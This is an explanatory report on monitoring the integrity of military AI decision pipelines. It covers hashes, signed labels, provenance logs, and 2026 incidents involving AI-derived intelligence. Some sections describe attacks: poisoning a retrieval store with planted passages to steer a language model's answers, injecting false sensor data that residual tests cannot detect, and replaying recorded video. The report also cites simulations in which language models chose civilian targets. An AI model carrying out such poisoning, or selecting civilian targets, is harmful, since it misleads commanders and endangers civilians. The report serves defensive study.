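# Continuous integrity monitoring of AI decision pipelines across military networks

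## AI decision pipelines in military networks, and what integrity means

A military AI decision pipeline is the chain of sensors, networks, computers and models that turns observations into a recommendation, which a person then approves or rejects. Continuous integrity monitoring checks, while the pipeline is in use, whether its data, models and links are still what officials approved, and whether an unaltered model still suits the conditions it operates in. Tests before fielding cannot settle either question, because the files on a vehicle and the weather around it can both change after the last test.

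### Systems in service in late 2026

The US military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to drone footage. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, who put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran had begun. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO bought a version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, its operational headquarters, a purchase mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. In an alliance, some sensors feeding the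 system may belong to another nation, which approved them under its own rules.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is newer and much less complete. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with a shared body of data. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divides NGC2 into four layers: transport (radios and satellite links), infrastructure (servers and storage), data, and the applications that soldiers use. The Army ended the prototype phase in July 2026 with a desert exercise. The general whose division tested the full system there called it "functional but not optimized", according to the Army's own account (DVIDS's *Army leaders*).

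The Army is fielding NGC2 in stages. In September, III Armored Corps was receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers, while I Corps was due to begin on all four layers in October (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but the commander responsible for fielding said in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) that the timeline depends on resources. Two divisions have also tried two different software prototypes. The approved system will therefore differ between Army units for some years.

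Agent Network is the newest of the three American systems. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the Pentagon announced it on 25 June 2026 and is building it partly on the Palantir technology behind Maven. An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools and data sources. The official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It also states that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The system is still in development, and no independent account of its performance yet supports the department's description.

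### From sensor to approval

These systems differ in purpose but share the same stages. The first is sensing. According to Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar and signals intelligence. Image detectors then search the pictures. These models return boxes around objects, each with a class such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. On Maven's display, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

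Detection may happen on the vehicle that carries the camera or on a distant server, so the network may carry either detections or raw images. In NGC2, the transport layer carries this data, and it has to function when links are weak, intermittent or under attack.

In the next stage, fusion, software decides which reports from different sensors refer to the same object and merges them. NGC2's data layer goes further by giving every application a common source. This removes the old discrepancies between an artillery map and a logistics map, but it also means that one altered record can reach every application at once, with no second system to check it against. Data also change format as they move through the pipeline, and GAO lists simpler data translation among the subjects of the Army's upcoming tests. A monitor has to allow for these translations because they are legitimate changes to the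 data.

At the end of the pipeline, models turn the merged picture into text and proposals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes tools that help a commander observe the battlefield from tools that suggest courses of action, and places Maven in the second group. One Maven component proposes which aircraft and munitions to assign to a target. A simpler tool summarizes the past 24 hours for the head of US Transportation Command in about 15 seconds, work that used to take four to five people hours. That comparison comes from an official's interview with one outlet, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, and nobody has confirmed it independently.

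A person makes the final decision, and Palantir says that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. At that rate, the person approving a target may have little chance to check it independently and depends heavily on the integrity of everything earlier in the pipeline.

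### A worked example: forty vehicles

Public accounts of real systems leave out most technical detail, so from here on this report uses an invented example. Forty vehicles patrol a river valley. Each carries a camera and a copy of the same image detector, which examines one picture a second and radios each detection with its time and position. A fusion node (a node is any computer in the network) merges the detections with radar tracks, each of which is the estimated path of a single object over time. A language model processes the merged list and writes a summary, which reports that six armoured vehicles are moving south towards the bridge and recommends sending a drone to confirm. An officer approves or rejects the recommendation.

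The forty detectors produce 2,400 lists of detections a minute. The officer reads one paragraph.

### Integrity and its neighbours

Data, a model or a message has integrity if it has not changed from its approved state without authorization. If the responsible official approves a new detector and all forty vehicles load it, none has lost integrity, even though every vehicle now runs a different file from the day before. Such changes will be routine in NGC2, where the Army plans continuous delivery of software from an industrial base of more than 60 companies.

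The approved state depends on the item. For a model file, it is one exact sequence of bits. A live image has no such reference, because nobody could approve its content before the camera took it. Officials can instead approve the camera and the software that processes its images, and an image keeps its integrity if it reaches the user unchanged or changed only by approved software. A language model's summary is harder still to check, because the model may word the same facts differently on two occasions, so there is no single correct text to compare it with.

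Integrity also depends on where the boundary of the item is drawn. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the model from the agent, which adds memory, tools and a control loop, and from the deployed system, which adds other agents and the human operators. If someone edits the standing instructions of the summary-writing model so that it leaves out all bridging equipment, the agent has lost its integrity even though the model file is unchanged.

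Accuracy is agreement with the facts, and an intact model can be inaccurate. A detector trained only on summer pictures will miss trucks under snow, even though it is exactly the file that officials approved. An intact model can also behave unacceptably. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Those models are now old and were never military products, so the rates are weak evidence about fielded systems. But nobody had tampered with the models, and a check of their files would have passed. Conversely, a model can stay accurate after losing its integrity, as when a stray electrical fault flips one bit in one of the detector's millions of numerical weights and the change is too small to affect any detection.

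Authenticity means that an item comes from the source it names. If malicious software on vehicle 17 deletes two trucks from the list before the vehicle's radio sends it, the message is still authentic because it came from vehicle 17, but its content has lost integrity.

Availability means that data and services are there when someone needs them. Jamming that silences vehicle 17 for an hour destroys availability without altering any data. Selective loss can damage integrity too. An enemy who blocks only the messages about one road leaves every delivered message intact but still gives the recipient a false picture, so integrity has to cover the set of messages as well as each message in it.

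Reliability, finally, is the likelihood that a component performs its function for a stated time under stated conditions. A vehicle computer that crashes twice a day and restarts from the approved file is unreliable, but its integrity is intact. A component that is reliable but compromised is more dangerous. For example, a detector with a deliberately hidden flaw that appears only when a particular painted mark is in view may run for months without a recorded failure.

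### Fault, drift and tampering

Integrity monitoring has to deal with faults, drift and tampering, which differ in origin. A fault is an accident in hardware, software or handling. For example, if the clock on vehicle 17 runs two seconds slow, a truck moving at 15 metres a second appears 30 metres from its own radar track, and the fusion software may record two trucks instead of one. Drift is a change over time, not caused by an attack, in the inputs, the relation that the model has learned, or the system's behaviour. The arrival of winter is an obvious cause. Tampering is deliberate, unauthorised change to data, a model, software or a message. Someone with access to the depot's update laptop could, for instance, replace a detector with one that never reports bridge-laying vehicles.

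Under these definitions, camouflage is neither tampering nor, strictly, drift. An enemy who repaints his trucks to defeat the detector acts deliberately, but he changes nothing inside the pipeline, and the camera accurately records the repainted trucks. In practice, this resembles drift because the model is unchanged but the trucks no longer look like those it learned to recognize. Only a monitor that checks for this kind of mismatch has a chance of detecting the camouflage.

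All of these changes can happen without an error message. A detector returns boxes and scores for almost any image, fusion software returns tracks for almost any list of detections, and a language model turns any list it receives into fluent sentences. If the pipeline misses a truck, the officer's map shows an empty road, just as it would if no truck were there. Nobody in the valley has a list of true positions to count the misses against.

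Even a visible symptom seldom identifies its cause. Suppose detections of trucks fall by a tenth. If this happens on one vehicle out of forty, a dirty lens or a single compromised computer is a more likely cause than winter. If it happens on all forty at once, the cause could be winter or a malicious update, and comparing the vehicles with each other will not show which. Comparing the detector with the approved file might, because only the update would have changed the detector.

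### Hashes, signatures and baselines

Engineers use hashes to compare files without sending them whole across a weak radio link. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value. If a single bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 value. Each vehicle can therefore compute the hash of its detector and send 64 characters for comparison with the value on record.

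A hash on its own does not show who recorded it, so an attacker who can replace both the model and the stored hash will pass the check. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The approving office keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to every node. To sign a model file *m*, the office computes its hash *h(m)* and then computes a signature *s* from *h(m)* and the private key. Any node can use the public key to check whether *s* matches its copy of the file, but producing a valid *s* requires the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bits. It does not show that the model is good or that only the approving office has the key.

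A monitor compares a system against a baseline, which is a record of either its approved state or its normal behaviour. The recorded hash is a baseline of the first kind. For the second, engineers might record that a vehicle in this valley usually reports between 30 and 50 objects an hour. Unlike a hash, which either matches or does not, behaviour varies from hour to hour, so somebody has to choose how large a departure should raise an alert. Some alerts will be false alarms, raised when nothing relevant has changed. If a monitor tests each of the forty vehicles once a minute, and each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, the officer's staff will receive about 58 a day, or one every 25 minutes. Hash checks also raise false alarms, typically when an approved update reaches the vehicles before its new hash reaches the monitor.

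### The limits of a baseline

The central difficulty is that every monitor compares a system with a baseline, and a match proves only that the two agree. If the hidden flaw was in the detector before officials approved it, the approved hash is the hash of the flawed file, and all forty vehicles will match it every day. By the strict definition, they have kept their integrity. Behavioural baselines have the same problem. If an enemy was already interfering with the radio links during the week when engineers recorded normal traffic, the monitor will treat that interference as normal.

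A sound baseline can also go out of date. The record of 30 to 50 objects an hour no longer applies in winter, and a change of supplier has a similar effect. In March 2026 a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), reported that Maven used Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, which the Pentagon had recently declared a supply chain risk. Replacing a model for such a reason is an authorised change, but it can alter behaviour considerably. In Drinkall's simulations, Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so behaviour recorded under one model is a poor guide to the next. Richard and colleagues point out that agents that retain memory can also depart from their baseline without being replaced.

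Sometimes there is hardly time to make a baseline. During the Iran campaign, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 tools inside Maven in two weeks, with a first working version due within 24 hours of each request. The Vanguard USA reports that about half of the tools are still in use. A day is long enough to compute a hash of such a tool but far too short to learn how it normally behaves.

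## The integrity of data

Discussions of data integrity usually conflate four questions: who produced an item, whether anyone altered it afterwards, how old it is, and whether it is true. An item can pass checks on three of these and still mislead the officer who reads it. Each question needs its own technique, and no technique answers its question completely.

| Question | Technique | What may still be wrong |
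|---|---|---|
| Who produced the item? | Digital signature and a list of known keys | An intruder may hold the producer's key |
| Has anyone altered it since? | Hash under a signature; hash-chained log | The content may have been wrong from the start |
| How old is it? | Signed dates of observation and review | The object may have changed since the last look |
| Is it true? | Comparison with independent sources | The sources may share an origin that nobody recorded |

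Cryptography can largely establish who produced a piece of data and whether anyone altered it. It can help establish the data's age only if somebody recorded the right date, and it cannot show whether the data is true. Two failures during the 2026 war with Iran involved the age and truth of data, and the accounts of them include no reports of tampering.

### Signing a record together with its label

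Suppose the detector on vehicle 17, one of the forty in the valley, finds a truck. Creating a record of the detection that other nodes can check takes four steps.

1. The vehicle's computer writes the detection in a fixed layout: class, confidence score, position, time of the picture, and the hash of the picture. The layout has to be fixed because one extra space would change the record's hash. The picture's hash ties the detection to a single image, even if the image stays on the vehicle to save bandwidth.
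2. The computer writes a label containing metadata (data about the record), such as its originator, its secrecy classification and the countries that may receive it.
3. It hashes the record and the label, puts the two hashes in a short list, and signs the list with the vehicle's private key.
4. The receiving node recomputes both hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the vehicle's public key.

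Engineers call signing a picture and its metadata together "binding" the metadata to the data. If the signature covered only the picture, someone could attach today's date to a picture from last winter, or replace a restrictive label with one that permits release to every ally, and the signature would still be valid.

NATO covers data labeling in two standardization agreements (STANAGs). STANAG 4774 defines the format of a confidentiality label, which states the security policy that applies, the classification, and categories such as the nations cleared to receive the item. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind metadata to data. The label can sit inside the file, wrap around it, or stay in a separate file that points to it. A digital signature on the binding is optional. An unsigned binding shows which label was intended for which file, but an intruder can rewrite it.

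The Zero Trust Data Format, developed by the United States and its closest allies, combines such labels with encryption. Software encrypts the data in segments and computes a check value for each segment and another over all of them. A manifest accompanies the encrypted data and contains these values, the label, and the rules on who may open the package. A separate server releases the decryption key only to readers who satisfy the rules. In the open-source format it builds on, the overall check value depends on the same secret key that readers receive, so any authorised reader could alter the data and compute a new, valid check value. The producer must also sign the content with its own private key to show which key holder wrote it.

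A STANAG 4774 label concerns secrecy and has no field for reliability. Since STANAG 4778 can bind any kind of metadata, a force could add fields for reliability, such as the date of observation. If an analyst pastes a 2019 picture into a report today, the record has today's date and a valid signature, and only a separate date for the picture would reveal its age.

### Logs and lineage

A signature protects one record. To protect a history, engineers chain the entries of a log. If *eₙ* is the *n*th entry and H is the hash function, the log stores

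*hₙ* = H(*hₙ₋₁* ‖ *eₙ*),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash thus depends on every earlier entry. If someone later edits, deletes or reorders entry 500, then *h₅₀₀* changes, and so does every hash after it.

An intruder who controls the log server can recompute all of those hashes so that the chain looks intact. The server therefore has to send its latest hash at intervals to a machine that the intruder does not control, such as one at another headquarters. If it does so every hour, nobody can rewrite anything older than an hour without creating a mismatch. Some logs arrange the hashes in a tree instead, which reduces the data needed to check an entry. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a particular entry is present, and a weak radio link can carry that many. Neither a chain nor a tree can expose an entry that was false when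 someone wrote it, or an event that nobody logged.

Lineage is the part of provenance that links an item to the items it was made from. The World Wide Web Consortium published a standard model for it, PROV, in 2013. PROV describes entities (things such as a picture or a report), activities (processes that use some entities and generate others) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). In the valley, a detection run is an activity that used one picture and generated one detection, and the computer on vehicle 17 is the responsible agent. The fused track derives from that detection and a radar return, and the written summary derives from the track.

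Staff can follow these links in both directions. They can trace a recommendation back to the pictures it was based on. If technicians discover that vehicle 17 was compromised from 06:00, a forward search lists every track and summary that used its detections after that time. But PROV is only a vocabulary, so its graph is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. Language models also make the graph less precise, because software can record which tracks it gave to the summary-writing model, but not which of them led the model to write "moving south".

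Government advice concentrates on these methods. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, the FBI, and partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, a set of ten practices for organisations that train or run AI systems. It recommends tracking provenance in a signed database with an append-only ledger, verifying hashes in storage and in transit, and signing each revision of a dataset with algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. It also recommends trusted computing infrastructure, access controls, encryption, secure storage and deletion, privacy-preserving techniques and repeated risk assessments. Most of its concrete measures concern who produced the data, who may access it and whether anyone altered it, though it also discusses inaccurate data and drift and advises organisations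 to check datasets before ingesting them. An organisation could follow nearly all of these measures and still circulate the report in the next case.

### The report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East earlier in the year because of a faulty intelligence report. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and the other press accounts are based on CNN's. The military has not confirmed the episode. No source is reported to have alleged tampering, and the technical checks the networks ran are not publicly known. But the sources' account of the report's path shows which checks it could have passed.

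It began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. That intelligence could have carried a valid signature and label, and the sources reported no fault in it.

An analyst at Special Operations Command then gave the intelligence about the manifest to a chatbot. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. If it was a government product, its model file could have matched the approved hash. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases, and each item could also have been authentic and unaltered. The chatbot concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. This false claim entered the chain here, in newly written text that no hash could check.

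According to Ynetnews, the analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated the report. Comparing it with the chatbot's answer could have shown that the formatting step preserved the claim. The analyst could have signed the report, and every recipient could then have verified that it came from a real analyst and that nobody had changed it on the way.

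According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the material and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

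A label on the sentence about nuclear components could have revealed part of that discovery hours earlier. It would have read "inferred by a language model" and listed the manifest report and the other inputs. It would also have shown whether any input stated the conclusion directly and whether a person had checked the conclusion. A recipient would have known at once that the decisive claim was a machine's reading of a manifest, and could have asked a specialist to read the manifest too. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analysis, already requires analysts to distinguish source information from their own assumptions and judgments.

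The label would not have corrected the mistake, and a human analyst's reading of the same manifest would also have been an inference. The second use of AI could also have removed the label, since a model can drop a caveat when it rewrites a text. Software outside the model would therefore have to carry the label from the draft to the finished report. A label also needs a rule for its use, for example that nobody orders a boarding based on a model's inference until a named person has traced the inference to its sources. According to Ynetnews, officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before operational use.

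### A record seven years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US attack hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*; other counts differ. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so the details come mainly from anonymous officials. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

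The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base by 2016, and a football field and brightly painted structures by about 2018, but the US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Bloomberg reported in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a software tool with no link to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years and never updated the entry. The New York Times separately found that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had refreshed in seven years.

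A signature and hash check on that entry would probably have passed. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the data, according to a preliminary finding that Futurism quotes from the New York Times, and no account suggests that anyone altered it. By the strict definition, the record kept its integrity even though the site had changed.

Analysts can measure a record's age and use it to estimate the chance that the record is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one site in fifty changes its use each year. After seven years the chance that a record is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, so a list of 1,000 such records would contain roughly 130 errors. Age has to be counted from the last observation rather than the last review, because a reviewer who looks again at the same old picture updates the review date but learns nothing new about the site.

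The Pentagon's systems may have performed this check. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the attack on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. If the report is accurate, it weakens the argument for relying on labels alone, because commanders could proceed without resolving the warning. A system that blocks approval until someone has examined a new picture would be harder to override, but it would also delay attacks on every legitimate target with an old record.

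Press accounts differ on the part that AI played, but they are compatible. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the error to human analysts and a database that they failed to update. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, relaying a later Bloomberg investigation, reports that some staff at US Central Command seemed to expect Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. Neither account describes a model inventing the target, and people can rely too heavily on software that did not cause the original error. The staff appear to have relied on Maven to catch outdated data, which Palantir did not consider part of its job.

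Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have changed Maven to reassess underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. According to The Yeshiva World, it still cannot correct the authoritative databases. This restriction prevents a mistaken model from overwriting the official record, but it also leaves errors in place for every other user until a person edits the entry.

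### Sources that share an origin

Testing whether an item is true requires evidence from another source. Suppose that one ship in a hundred carries contraband, and that an intelligence source is right about any given ship nine times in ten. If the source reports contraband, the probability that the ship carries it rises from 1% to only about 8%, because so few ships carry contraband that false reports of it outnumber true ones by eleven to one. A second source that errs independently and agrees with the first raises the probability to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. If all three are rewordings of a single report, the probability stays at 8%, even though the officer sees three documents that agree.

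Such copying is easy to miss. If another headquarters had cited the report on the Chinese ship in its own assessment, a reader could have counted two sources for a claim that came from one chatbot. Checking the claim with a second chatbot would have been a weak test if that chatbot had received the same documents, and even weaker if its training had given it the same misconception about the cargo.

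The targeting database shows how a system's design can make a check lose its independence. According to the Los Angeles Times, current US targeting doctrine treats the database as the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists. Comparing the two lists can therefore miss an error in the database. A school recorded there as a naval facility may appear on the target list and be missing from the no-strike list, and the comparison will find no conflict. Semafor notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Whoever compiled those listings did not copy them from an American database, so they are a useful check even if they are less reliable in general.

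Software can use lineage records to trace each report back to its original observations and count how many are distinct. The count fails where the record is incomplete, for instance when a web article does not name its source. Sensors that observe the same object at the same time allow a stricter, numerical comparison, which is used to monitor network links.

### Corrupted document stores

Many deployed language models use retrieval-augmented generation, which lets them answer from a document store as well as from what they learned in training. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Someone who corrupts the store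 can therefore change the answers without altering the model file, whereas poisoned training data changes the model itself.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that a few planted passages can corrupt a model's answers. One part of each passage, in the simplest version a copy of the expected question, made the software retrieve it. The other part led the model towards a false answer of the attacker's choice. With five such passages per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. That figure may not carry over to current military systems, because the models tested are now old and the attackers knew the questions in advance. But so few passages were enough because the model receives only the handful that rank closest to the question, and this does carry over. Millions of genuine documents give no protection if the planted ones rank above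 them.

In the valley, an enemy with access to the store could add five engineering notes stating that the northern bridge cannot bear armoured vehicles. If an officer then asks whether tanks can cross it, the model may answer no and cite all five.

Signatures help if the store accepts only documents from known authors, and a hash tree over the whole store exposes silent edits to old documents. The store changes legitimately every hour, so the monitor needs a new approved hash for each version. It should also log the hash of every passage the software retrieves, so investigators can reconstruct what the model was given. Limiting how many passages may come from one author would stop five notes from a single account from filling all the retrieval slots. A false note written by an insider under a valid account passes all these checks. Only a comparison with an independent source, such as a recent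 picture of tanks on the bridge, could reveal the lie.

Honest mistakes can enter a store in the same way. If the report on the Chinese ship had entered one before officials found the error, later queries about the ship could have retrieved it as a properly formatted intelligence report with a valid signature. Staff would then have had to delete the report, follow its lineage forward, and withdraw every summary that drew on it, including any notes an AI agent had saved in its own memory.

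## The integrity of network links

Vehicle 17 radios a short list of detections to the fusion node once a second. Signing every list would take up space on a weak link, so many protocols protect streams of short messages with a message authentication code (MAC) instead. The sender and receiver share a secret key *K*. The sender uses the key and the message *m* to compute a short tag, *t* = MAC(*K*, *m*), and transmits the tag with the message. The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the two tags differ.

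A matching tag proves that somebody who holds *K* produced exactly this message, but not which holder. If all forty vehicles use one key, an intruder on any of them can send detections in the name of vehicle 17, so each vehicle needs its own key. The tag also does not prove when the sender produced the message. An enemy who can neither read nor forge messages can still carry out a replay attack by recording "no vehicles on the north road" at noon and transmitting it again at two, when tanks are on the road. The tag will match because the message is genuine.

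### Order and time

Sequence numbers stop simple replays. The sender numbers each message and includes the number when calculating the tag, and the receiver accepts each number only once. This protection fails if vehicle 17 restarts and counts from zero again with the same key, because recordings from the previous run may then pass as new.

The receiver can also use the message numbers to detect loss. If message 4,118 follows message 4,115, two messages are missing, though the gap does not show what they contained or whether a hill or a jammer blocked them. The receiver cannot see the gap until a later message arrives. On many links, the sender therefore transmits at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report, so the receiver notices silence within seconds.

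Delay is harder to detect. Suppose an enemy jams the direct path from vehicle 17 and relays every message 40 seconds late. The numbers arrive in order, with no gaps or repeats, but if the vehicle is moving at 15 metres a second, it is now 600 metres from its reported position. A trusted timestamp, taken from a clock that the enemy cannot set and covered by the tag, shows how old each message is. The receiver still has to allow for ordinary delay. If a relay station in the hills sometimes needs 30 seconds, the receiver must accept messages that old, and the enemy can hold back every message for almost as long, so the vehicle may be up to 450 metres from where the map shows it.

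None of these checks shows whether the content is true. If vehicle 17 has its own position wrong, it will report the wrong position for every truck it detects, and only a comparison with other sensors can reveal the error.

### Agreement between sensors

The usual comparison is a residual test. Let *x* be the list of *n* unknown quantities, such as positions, and *z* the list of *m* sensor readings. The monitor assumes that

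*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *e* is random error and *H* is a matrix, a table of numbers that specifies what each sensor should read for any given *x*. (It has nothing to do with the hash function H.) Software finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to more accurate sensors. It then computes the residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between what each sensor reported and what the combined estimate implies that it should have reported.

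The monitor divides each residual by that sensor's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Published tables give the value that the sum will exceed with any chosen probability when no reading has been falsified.

Suppose three vehicles watch the same truck and each estimates its distance from the bridge in kilometres, with a standard error of 0.2. They report 10.0, 10.2 and 13.0. With one unknown and equally accurate sensors, the best estimate is the mean, 11.07. The residuals are −1.07, −0.87 and 1.93. Their squares add up to 5.63, and dividing by 0.2² gives a test statistic of about 141. With two degrees of freedom, readings that have not been tampered with would produce a statistic above 9.21 in only one test in a hundred, so the monitor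 raises an alert.

Suppose the vehicles report 10.0, 10.2 and 10.1. The mean is 10.1 and the statistic is 0.5, far below the threshold. If an enemy adds 3 to every reading, the mean also rises by 3, to 13.1, so the residuals do not change. The statistic is still 0.5, even though the map shows the truck three kilometres out of place.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, presented this weakness as a general one. They were studying control centres that estimate the condition of an electricity grid from its meters. The fuller journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), proves that the test cannot detect any false data of the form *Hc*, where *c* is any error the attacker chooses. Adding *Hc* to the readings moves the best estimate from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, so the new residual is

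(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the old one. In the valley, *H* is a column of three ones and *c* is 3.

An attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* sensors can always construct such data. For the truck, that means all three vehicles. In a large network, a small fraction of the sensors may be enough, because only a few measure any one quantity. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that altering 10 of them was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen variable. Likewise, if only three of forty vehicles can see a truck, an enemy needs to control only those three to falsify its position.

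An attacker who controlled two of the three vehicles would trigger the alert but could still mislead the staff. With one honest reading of 10.0 and false ones of 13.0 and 13.1, the statistic is about 155. A common remedy is to discard the reading with the largest residual and test again, but here that would remove the honest reading and leave two false ones that agree almost perfectly. If the other two vehicles agree exactly, a single compromised vehicle can shift its reading by about 0.7 kilometres without crossing the threshold, which moves the estimate by a quarter of a kilometre.

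The proof depends on demanding assumptions. The attacker must know *H*, which normally only the control centre has and which, for a power grid, changes with maintenance and equipment failures. The attacker must also be able to alter the meters or their data, and many meters are in guarded substations. The proof uses a linear model, but flows in a real grid are nonlinear, so Liu and colleagues expect the attack to have less effect on large grids. They also think experienced operators may notice something odd. In the valley, *H* depends on each vehicle's position and the direction of its camera, so it changes whenever a vehicle moves. But these assumptions apply to an attacker who alters the sensors one by one. Anything that shifts all the sensors together produces the same undetectable error, and the attacker then needs to know much less.

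### Closing the blind spot

One defense is to protect some of the sensors. If the enemy cannot alter the reading from one of the three vehicles, he cannot add 3 to every reading, and the test works again. With *n* unknowns, the protected sensors must determine all *n* on their own, so there must be at least *n* of them. A force that tracks 200 trucks this way would need 200 protected measurements, so in practice it has to choose which trucks matter most.

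Another check is to compare the estimate with physical facts that the enemy cannot change. A truck cannot move three kilometres in a second or drive across a lake. A patient enemy can avoid the speed check by increasing the position error by one metre a second, which produces the same three-kilometre error after 50 minutes. A sensor that works on a different principle from the cameras is harder to deceive along with them. A microphone beside the road, for example, would record no engine where the map shows the truck.

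Replay can also happen before a message reaches the network. An enemy who taps the cable between the camera and the computer on vehicle 17 can play an hour-old video into it, and the computer will add new numbers, correct times and valid tags to the detections. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, Sinopoli compares the method to intruders replaying recorded security video. The recording has the same statistics as live data. In *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson explain that in some control systems the old readings soon diverge from the predictions, and the residual test catches them. In others, the test detects the replay no more often than it raises false alarms.

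For the second case, Mo and Sinopoli proposed what is now called a physical watermark. The controller adds small random movements to its normal commands and checks that the sensors register them. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues call such methods active detection, unlike passive tests that only process the data they receive.

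On vehicle 17, the monitor could turn the camera by a small random angle each second and check that a distant church tower moves by the right amount in the picture. Suppose the random turns and the error in measuring them both have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. With live video, the squared difference between the predicted and measured angle, divided by the error variance, averages 1. With a recording it averages 3, because the picture shows an old random turn and lacks the new one. Over 20 turns, the sum should be about 20 for live video and 60 for a recording. Live video would stay below 37.6 99% of the time, so with that threshold the monitor would catch a recording about nine times in ten within 20 seconds.

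The watermark makes the camera's pictures slightly worse because it keeps the camera moving. In the systems that Liu, Mo and Johansson describe, control performance falls and detection improves in proportion to the variance of the added signal, so engineers can calculate the best compromise. The method also needs an accurate model of how the system responds. An attacker who has such a model may defeat the watermark by calculating the expected response and adding it to the recording.

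### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver runs a residual test of its own. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A fifth lets it check whether the distances agree, and a sixth usually lets it identify the faulty satellite. If one satellite's clock fails and its distance is wrong by 500 metres, that distance will be inconsistent with the others.

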